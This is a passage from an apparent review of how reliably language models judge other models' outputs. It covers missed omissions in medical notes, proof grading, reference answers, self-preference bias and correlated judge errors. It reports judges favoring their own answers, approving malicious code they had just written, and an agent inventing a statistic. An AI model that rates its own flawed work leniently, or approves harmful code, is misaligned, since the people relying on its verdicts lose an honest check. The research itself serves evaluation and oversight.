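| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

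Telling the judge to check for completeness (second row) raised the share of omissions it caught from 9.6% to 40.3%, mainly because it became more willing to flag any note. In signal detection terms, its criterion $c$ fell from about 1.33 to 0.36, while its sensitivity $d'$ rose only from 0.04 to 0.23.

Two Gemini-family judges showed the same gap, with win rates of 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But the better one was somewhat useful for judging single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 1–4%. It also used extended reasoning, which the researchers couldn't switch off, so that may explain the difference rather than the model family.

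Physicians' labels in a separate dataset confirm that the main judge can detect altered content. The omission labels have no comparable outside check. They record whether the note contains a fact from the transcript, but a good note can leave some facts out.

### Why an absence is hard to see

Fox and colleagues attribute the problem partly to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to others. Roughly, each token has a "key" that other tokens can match against, and a deleted sentence leaves no tokens and therefore no keys. *AbsenceBench* (2025) proposed this explanation after showing models an original document alongside an edited one. Fox and colleagues report that the models found insertions well but did far worse on deletions, and that placing markers at the gaps recovered much of the lost performance. A judge of medical notes can't use such markers,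 because someone would first have to know where the gaps are.

The missing fact does have keys in the transcript, though, so a judge could find the omission by going through the transcript and looking for each fact in the note. An open question like "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell the judge which facts to look for. If the judge goes through the note instead, it can check every sentence against the transcript and still miss the omission.

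Some omissions are easier to notice because the remaining text shows that something should be there. In Ghafouri's experiment, the hospital benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, but judges with the full record flagged 95% of them. The record still contained the order, so a judge that knew the order required a check could look for one.

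People may also have trouble noticing omissions, but the evidence is mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 800 online participants flagged 39% of explanations with omissions, 69% of those with contradictions, and 16% of sound ones.

### Remedies that do not work, and two that partly do

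Fox and colleagues tried changing the judge's criteria, answer format, number of votes, instruction wording, and finally the entire prompt. They rewrote the entire prompt with an optimizer called GEPA, which tests a prompt on examples, revises it using feedback on the mistakes, and keeps the new version if it scores better. These changes mostly shifted the threshold. GEPA's rewrite of the best ordinary judge's prompt raised the win rate by only 0.004 on consultations held out from the optimization.

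Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions did more than that, raising detection from 13.1% to 25.6% while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Park and colleagues found a larger effect: a prompt that listed error types raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with 20% false alarms in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% but had 50% false alarms. Compared with the prompt that listed error types, it made the judge more likely to report an omission but no better at telling whether there was one. The size of the gain from listing error types is uncertain, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of which prompt produced its main results. An explanation of one moral judgment probably also has fewer places for an omission than a full consultation does.

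What helped most with the medical notes was turning the open question into many closed ones. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A second check removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is present in the note.
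4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

The other successful method needs only one call to a model. It uses a prompt that GEPA produced in an early search, which instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt performed poorly at first because the judge had no extended reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens. It worked much better once the judge had room to reason. The system flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

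| | Pipeline | Single-call prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Win rate on added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

These rates give both methods a $d'$ of about 1.2, so the single-call prompt seems to catch more omissions mainly because its threshold is lower. The pipeline has the advantage of naming the missing fact. But it is bad at catching false additions, because they don't remove any of the listed facts, so it needs another judge alongside it.

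Extra reasoning explains only part of the improvement. On a held-out set of notes, extra reasoning raised an ordinary judge's win rate on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Giving the ordinary judge a list of facts, without the extra reasoning, raised the rate to 0.634. A simpler pipeline that asked about each fact separately, with no extended reasoning at the checking stage, reached 0.786. The list accounted for about a third of the pipeline's gain, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

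The list also has to be selective. A cruder method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged nearly every sound note, because normal notes don't record everything said.

Even after a judge notices an omission, the system can give it too little weight. When Fox and colleagues averaged the pipeline's verdicts into one coverage score per note, sound notes averaged 95.3% and notes with omissions 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this score caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

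With the same thresholds, the false alarm rate on 261 real notes from commercial scribes rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single-call prompt, because real notes leave out more facts overall. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since the earlier reviewers who cleared the notes could have missed omissions. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, the single-call prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

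### When the note still mentions the fact elsewhere

Both methods failed when a note had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. For example, the examination section may no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusion relies on. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single-call prompt flagged four, about the same share as for sound notes. Excluding these notes raises detection to 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single-call prompt.

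It is debatable whether the judges were wrong here, since their task was to check whether the note contains the fact, and it does. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full dataset, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where someone checking the relevant section wouldn't see it. But in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, so a doctor who read the whole note could still find it. Checking each section separately might catch these cases, though the researchers haven't tested that.

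### Flaws that the judge notes but the system ignores

A system can also miss flaws that its judge has noticed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, such as a statistic the agent made up. The automated judging system caught two. With only nine problems, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the system's final pass-or-fail check passed every conversation.

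The judge's notes show that it noticed many suspected bugs, even though the results look like a severe perception failure. It described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the step where a customer confirms the order. But the rubric covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check ignored the rubric scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

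Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its observations. They propose adding the missing categories to the rubric and letting low scores fail a conversation. These changes would give weight to problems that now have none, but they might cause many false alarms. The judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of the 220 conversations, whereas two people who labeled a sample of 80 found defects in only 15 and 9 of them. Without human labels for the conversations the judge flagged, we can't tell how many of its notes described real defects.

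## Can a judge grade a problem it cannot solve?

A judge can read every word of an answer and still fail to recognize that it is wrong, because it lacks the necessary knowledge or skill. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question where this could happen. A business leases telephones for two years, pays $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year, and has to report its lease expense for the first nine months. The correct expense is $7,875, because the rule for low-value leases spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. A judge that didn't know this rule might perceive $3,000, the amount paid by then, as the correct answer, which would be a perception error.

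If judges could grade only the problems they can solve, they would be least useful on the hardest problems, where human grading costs the most. Whether they have this limit depends partly on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one.

### Why checking might be easier

Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) uses this example to explain "verification asymmetry", the idea that checking is often easier than solving. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that the asymmetry holds for language models and justifies this by P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly.

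The conjecture applies only where an answer comes with something short to check, which computer scientists call a certificate. Proposed factors are their own certificate, but a judge has to redo the calculation to check the bare answer "$7,875". A proof is supposed to be a certificate, but proofs in ordinary language skip steps. To discover that a skipped step is false, a judge may have to find a counterexample, which can be as hard as solving the original problem.

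The argument also assumes that the judge checks the answer, but it could instead accept whatever resembles a correct one. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, showed older models two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. When the generally weaker solver was right and the stronger one was wrong, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Simple features of writing style also predicted 70–75% of verdicts.

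The style result alone doesn't prove that the judges ignored the mathematics, since stronger solvers, which are right more often, may also write differently. The low accuracy is stronger evidence, because a judge that checked the work properly would choose the correct solution whoever wrote it. However, the judge may also fail on problems that the stronger solver gets wrong.

### Evidence for and against

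*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, whether in multiple-choice reasoning, programming or multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and they missed local errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria helped.

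*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more optimistic result on harder mathematics, which suggests that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and marked 58% of the steps correct. Each model also judged its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps it judged correctly (the verification rate) was higher than the share it had gotten right (the solve rate).

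But a judge can beat the solve rate without being good. One that accepts every step has a verification rate exactly equal to the solve rate. More generally, if $s$ is the solve rate and $H$ and $FA$ are the judge's hit and false-alarm rates, then

$$\text{verification rate} - s = (1-s)H - s\,FA.$$

The judge's accuracy is therefore higher than the solve rate whenever the judge rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones. GPT-4.1's scores on the full benchmark imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only 14% of incorrect ones. Even so, it would have agreed with about 63% of the human labels, compared with 58% for a judge that accepted everything.

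The models' separate scores as judges are more informative. The table gives their balanced accuracy and the sensitivity, $d'$, that the published scores imply if the distributions for correct and incorrect steps have equal widths:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Implied $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 1.0 |

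Pandit and colleagues found that the weakest of their 29 verifiers marked nearly every step correct, and they conclude that these verifiers can't catch errors. The verifiers' scores suggest that leniency was also part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 could tell correct steps from incorrect ones nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was much more lenient and caught about 44% of incorrect steps, compared with Gemini's 79%. GPT-4.1 was both lenient and much worse at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

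Some of the errors that judges accepted were persuasive. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held for a single input and then treated it as true for every input. The judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the unsupported generalization. Longer reasoning helped some judges find more errors. On a 100-point measure that penalizes uneven accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. A majority vote over many brief judgments did little to improve the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

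### Harder problems and stronger solvers

Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of the problem, the solver and the judge. They had 15 models solve more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Judges accepted correct solutions more often when the problems were easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they caught. When a judge tries to solve a hard problem itself and makes a mistake, it may reject a correct solution because the answers don't match. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the judges' reasoning.

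A solver's strength mainly affected whether judges caught its errors. Wrong solutions from stronger solvers were much harder to detect, so filtering solutions with a judge helped weaker solvers more. Filtering with GPT-4o shrank the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B by 76%.

Better solvers were generally better judges too, but the relationship depended on how hard the problem was. On easy problems, extra solving ability made little difference to judging. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard ones it improved only once solving ability passed a certain level.

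In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge improves a system's final answers. In their study of 37 models and nine benchmarks, a solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. The "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without a judge. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited more than others, as one would expect if their answers are easier to check.

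Self-checking may yield small gains partly because the model already checks its work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the errors it can detect, checking again will turn up fewer.

### The same judge can seem better or worse at verifying

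Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of metric. Take the agreeable judge from the earlier example, which accepts 96% of sound answers and catches 25% of flawed ones. Suppose it judges its own solutions and these rates stay the same whatever share of problems it solves:

| Share of problems it solves | Accuracy judging its own solutions | Accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong solutions |
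|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 60.5% |
| 60% | 68% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 89% | 60.5% |

The model looks better at verifying than solving when it solves 60% of the problems. At 90%, it looks slightly worse at verifying than solving when it judges its own solutions, and far worse when it judges the even mix, though its ability to judge hasn't changed. Guessing also affects the comparison, because it gives 50% accuracy on an even mix of yes-or-no verdicts but almost never solves a problem with an open-ended answer.

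Verifier gain is also easy to make positive, since a judge only has to accept correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones. At a solve rate of 60%, about 66% of the answers the agreeable judge accepts are correct, a gain of 6 points.

How well a judge grades also depends on the task and the source of the errors. A judge can check many steps in a written proof but has little to check in a multiple-choice answer without reasoning. An error introduced by a small change to a correct solution can leave the rest convincing, whereas a weak solver may make several obvious mistakes. The results are therefore compatible. A model can be worse at judging than solving on questions it usually gets right, and still catch some of its own errors on problems it usually gets wrong.

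### Newer judges on mathematical proofs

The models in these experiments are no longer the best available, but newer ones still have trouble grading proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between grades more than small ones.

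Without a reference solution or marking scheme, no model scored above 0.53. With both, every model still scored below 0.70, compared with 0.76 between two experts. Some models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the extra material. They often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

The extra material combines a reference solution, which can help a judge recognize an error, with a marking scheme, which specifies how many points to deduct for it. If the judge grades better with both, the improvement could come from better perception, better weights or a mixture.

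Some judges didn't make full use of the material they were given. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then assess how fair each grade was, with extra attempts for the most promising ones. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.45 with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts and 0.63 with this method, which also cut its average overgrading from 1.4 points to 0.3. Gemini had the same reference and marking scheme both times, so missing information didn't cause all of its original mistakes.

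Reference solutions may help weaker judges most. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight judges, when given a reference, were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at deciding whether a proof should pass, and cost 10 to 100 times less. The paper contrasts this with earlier results in which cheap judges trailed by about 10%, and suggests that the reference left the judge less to work out for itself.

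### Giving the judge a trusted solution

The reference-answer test uses this effect to diagnose an error. If a judge gives a wrong verdict, the evaluator adds a trusted solution to the prompt, changes nothing else, and asks again. If the error disappears, the judge probably hadn't recognized what was wrong with the answer. But the test doesn't show whether the judge could have solved the problem on its own.

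An early experiment shows why these cases need separating. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 sometimes misgraded elementary mathematics that it could solve when asked separately. They had it compare answers from two weak models to ten questions, in both orders, and counted how often it called an incorrect answer correct:

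| Procedure | Failures in 20 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 14 |
| Solving the problem first, with the answers in view | 6 |
| Receiving its own answer, written separately, as a reference | 3 |

GPT-4 wrote the reference answer itself, so the reference contained no outside knowledge. In many cases, GPT-4 copied a mistake from the answers it was judging, even when told to solve the problem independently. Writing its own solution before seeing those answers prevented this. The sample is tiny and the model old, but the experiment shows that a judge can know how to solve a problem and still make a perception error.

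Krumdick and colleagues tested what happens when the judge can't solve the problem. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts labeled the answers. Five of the models then served as judges. The table shows their kappa with the experts when they had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer:

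| Judge | Questions it had solved, no reference | Questions it had failed, no reference | Questions it had failed, own answer as reference | Questions it had failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

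The questions a judge failed may be harder to judge for other reasons, so the gap between solved and failed questions doesn't prove that missing knowledge caused the errors. The effect of the human reference is stronger evidence because it compares the same questions with and without it. Giving a judge its own answer helped only on questions it had solved, where it raised GPT-4o from 0.78 to 0.86. A judge's bias toward its own wrong answers may add to the problem.

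Two controls, on questions that GPT-4o had solved, suggest that the content of the reference matters, not just its presence. Across the five judges, overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with one from an unrelated question, 0.69 with the right human reference, and 0.21 with a version of it edited to be wrong. References written by GPT-4o and checked by people gave 0.61, so a reference can help even if a person didn't write it.

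The experiments suggest diagnosing a wrong verdict by having the judge grade again, first with its own separately written answer and then with a trusted solution. If its own answer corrects the verdict, the judge could probably solve the problem but the graded answer misled it. If only the trusted solution corrects it, the judge probably lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. If neither does, the cause is less clear.

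### When the judge has the solution and still gets it wrong

A judge given a trusted solution may still misread it or fail to compare it properly with the answer being graded. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small judges the correct answer to every closed-ended question. The best judge agreed with an automatic check 89.6% of the time. The top judges' agreement was 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Some disagreements could be mistakes by the automatic check, which has to extract the final answer from each solution.

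Even comparing an answer with the correct one can require reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B was right 71% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 95% when it could reason first. Someone who tested it only without reasoning might wrongly conclude that showing this judge the correct answer couldn't fix its errors.

A judge can also overrule the reference. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong references, the judges still accepted some answers that contradicted those references. Usually the judge wrongly reported that the answer and the reference agreed, but sometimes it identified the reference's mistake. Overruling is useful in the latter case, and bad references occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

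Clearer instructions can make a judge rely more on the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts gave judges little guidance on using a reference and brought only modest gains. One of its own prompts tells the judge to choose whichever answer is more similar to the reference. This makes the reference harder to ignore, but the judge could then penalize a correct answer that takes a different approach, as the judges in *CulturalRiddles* did.

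If a judge still makes the error when given a reference solution, it may have recognized the flaw and given it too little weight, or it may have failed to use the solution. Asking it separately whether the graded answer agrees with the reference can help distinguish these possibilities. A judge that grades correctly with the reference may only have matched the two final answers, and it could make the same mistake on the next problem if no reference is available.

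References are hardest to obtain for problems that only the newest models can solve, and statistically correcting a judge's bias can't fully replace them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of true labels required by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

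## Is self-preference a bias or a failure to see one's own mistakes?

A judge that misses errors on problems it can't solve should be especially likely to miss errors in its own answers. LLM judges do often rate their own answers above other models', which researchers call self-preference. This preference has at least three possible explanations. The judge's answers may be better, in which case there is no error. The judge may favor text that resembles its own, which is a weighting error because style affects the rating more than it should. Or the judge may make the same mistake when grading that it made when answering, which is a perception error.

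Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers can't show whether it is biased or failing to see its own mistakes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. The eight judges together also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so its preference for its own answers may partly reflect their quality.

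### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) had judges compare their own answers with those of a reference model. They determined independently which answer was better, using the correct solution for mathematics and the verdict of other models for open-ended questions.

Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better. Let $u$ be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and $m$ the same probability when it is better. The judge's bias is its average vote for itself minus the share of votes it deserves:

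$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u + a\,m - a = \underbrace{(1-a)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{a\,(1-m)}_{\text{unrecognized merit}}$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better 60% of the time, and the judge votes for it 80% of the time when it is better and 35% of the time when it is worse. The unearned credit is 14 points and the unrecognized merit is 12, so the bias is only 2 points even though the judge is wrong in 26% of comparisons. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on $u$.

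But a high $u$ doesn't prove self-preference either. A judge that can't tell two answers apart and guesses will pick its own worse answer half the time, and it would pick anyone else's worse answer just as often.

### Replacing the judge's bad answer with someone else's

To allow for this, Roytburg and colleagues introduced a control they call the evaluator-quality baseline:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than the reference model's.
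2. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference answer.
3. Have the judge compare the replacement with the same reference answer.
4. Subtract the judge's average vote for the replacement from its average vote for its own answer.

On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own losing answers an average vote of 37.6%. Replacing them with other models' losing answers lowered the average by 4.9 percentage points, to about 32.7%. Most of the vote that looked like self-preference would therefore have gone to a similarly poor answer from any model.

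The control accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across the experiments. The paper's abstract can be read as applying this figure only to the results that stayed statistically significant, but the introduction and conclusion support applying it to the experiments as a whole. The detailed results support this too, because 89.6% matches the average reduction across all of them except the four on news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge favored other models' bad answers over its own. Counting these as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

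The control shows that most of these errors don't depend on who wrote the answer. They could still come from weighing features badly rather than failing to perceive mistakes, since a judge that overweights confident prose would favor a confident wrong answer from any model. The replacement is "equally poor" only in that it lost to the same reference answer. Using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's gave similar but less precise results.

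About half of the results remained significant after the control, and larger Qwen2.5 judges tended to show more remaining self-preference. The table gives each judge's vote for its own worse answers, then how much that exceeds its vote for other models' losing answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | AlpacaEval: vote for itself | Excess, in points | MMLU: vote for itself | Excess, in points |
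|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 | 67.6% | 17.1 |

On AlpacaEval, the larger judges gave their own bad answers less credit overall, but more of that credit was specific to their own answers. This may explain why *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend, with self-preference falling as judges got larger. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave itself minus the win rate three stronger judges gave it, which was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But this measure also counts guessing as self-preference, because a very weak judge that guesses will give its own mostly losing answers about half the votes. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 49.8% to its own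 losing answers and 50.0% to those of other models.

### Newer judges still favor their own answers

The models in both studies date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Ansari and colleagues tested current models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found substantial self-preference when they compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the seven other judges. A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer closer to the top than the other judges did on average.

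All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B. Opus 5's effect could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already placed its answers about second. The average effect was 1.26 places when the judges had no grading criteria. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced the effect by only 0.09 places.

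This comparison rules out the explanation that a judge favors its own answers only because they are better, but it doesn't show that the judge is wrong. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe during pregnancy. It will recommend the drug in its answer and rate that recommendation highly when grading, while judges with correct information rank the answer lower. This looks like favoritism, but the model has failed to perceive its own mistake. If the model is right and the other judges are wrong, the same pattern appears without any error by the model. Ansari and colleagues couldn't separate these cases because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

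Some recent models favor competitors' answers over their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. It counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Of 20 judges, eight favored themselves and nine favored others. The difference ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this control doesn't show how other judges would rate the same answers. A judge that likes long answers from any model could appear to favor itself because it writes long ones.

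### Is it the style?

Several experiments suggest that familiar wording accounts for much of the remaining preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges favor answers from their own model family, such as Llama or Qwen. Each of the four families received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three, and adjusting for human preferences didn't reduce the effect.

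Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to its words. Accounting for predictability reduced their estimate of family preference by 61%. This result is correlational, and predictable text might also express ideas the judge shares, but rewriting experiments also suggest that wording matters. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's measured self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

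Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style altogether by having ten recent models each choose 20 story ingredients from 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Each model had recognizable tastes, but judges did not favor their own selections once the researchers accounted for selection quality and judge strictness. The estimated advantage for a judge's own selection was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

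Labels alone did affect the scores. Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, while those labeled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. So a claim of authorship can sway a judge that shows no preference without it. But in the medical test, the names slightly weakened self-preference, so a label's effect may depend on its wording or the task.

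### When a model checks work it has just done

The evidence for blindness to one's own mistakes comes mostly from models checking their work within a conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is the proportional loss when the error appears to be the model's own:

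$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. The models evidently knew enough to correct many of the errors, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot. No one had asked the models to grade anything, so the experiment measured whether they started checking, not whether they judged fairly.

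Models had a much harder time catching errors they had made naturally, and caught only 4.3–10.8% of them when Tsui presented them as someone else's. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest, which fits the finding that judges give similar credit to their own and other models' bad answers.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares how models rated their own work in a new conversation and right after producing it. In a test on code patches, the model rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the patch came from its previous turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose mainly for broken patches, so the model didn't just become more lenient overall.

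Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias was also weak or absent when the researchers put another model's work in the same position in the conversation. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions if they had just written it. The same model could spot many of these problems in a new conversation. Starting one before asking for a verdict is therefore an obvious precaution, but it can't help with mistakes the model doesn't recognize in any setting.

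### Judges that miss the same flaws

Using several judges reduces the effect of a preference that only one of them has. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, but averaging all eight rankings cuts that advantage to about 0.37 places. Averaging helps less when all the judges miss the same flaw.

Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of flaws. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a flaw when exactly two judges miss it or all three do:

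$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

The majority misses 21.6% of flaws. If all three judges miss the same flaws, it misses 30%, and the extra judges add nothing.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

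$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Using judges from different model families lowers the correlation between their errors, but this may not help much. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If each judge misses 30% of false claims, that difference lowers the share missed by both from 16.6% to 14.5%. Reducing each judge's misses to 25% would lower it further, to 13.0%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. In the actual tests, both judges missed 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families gave no consistent benefit. Both methods used probes on the models' activations instead of their written verdicts.

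Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in written verdicts. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts the number of judges, $k$, and their average correlation, $\bar\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

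$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. But the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

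### What juries and vetoes achieve

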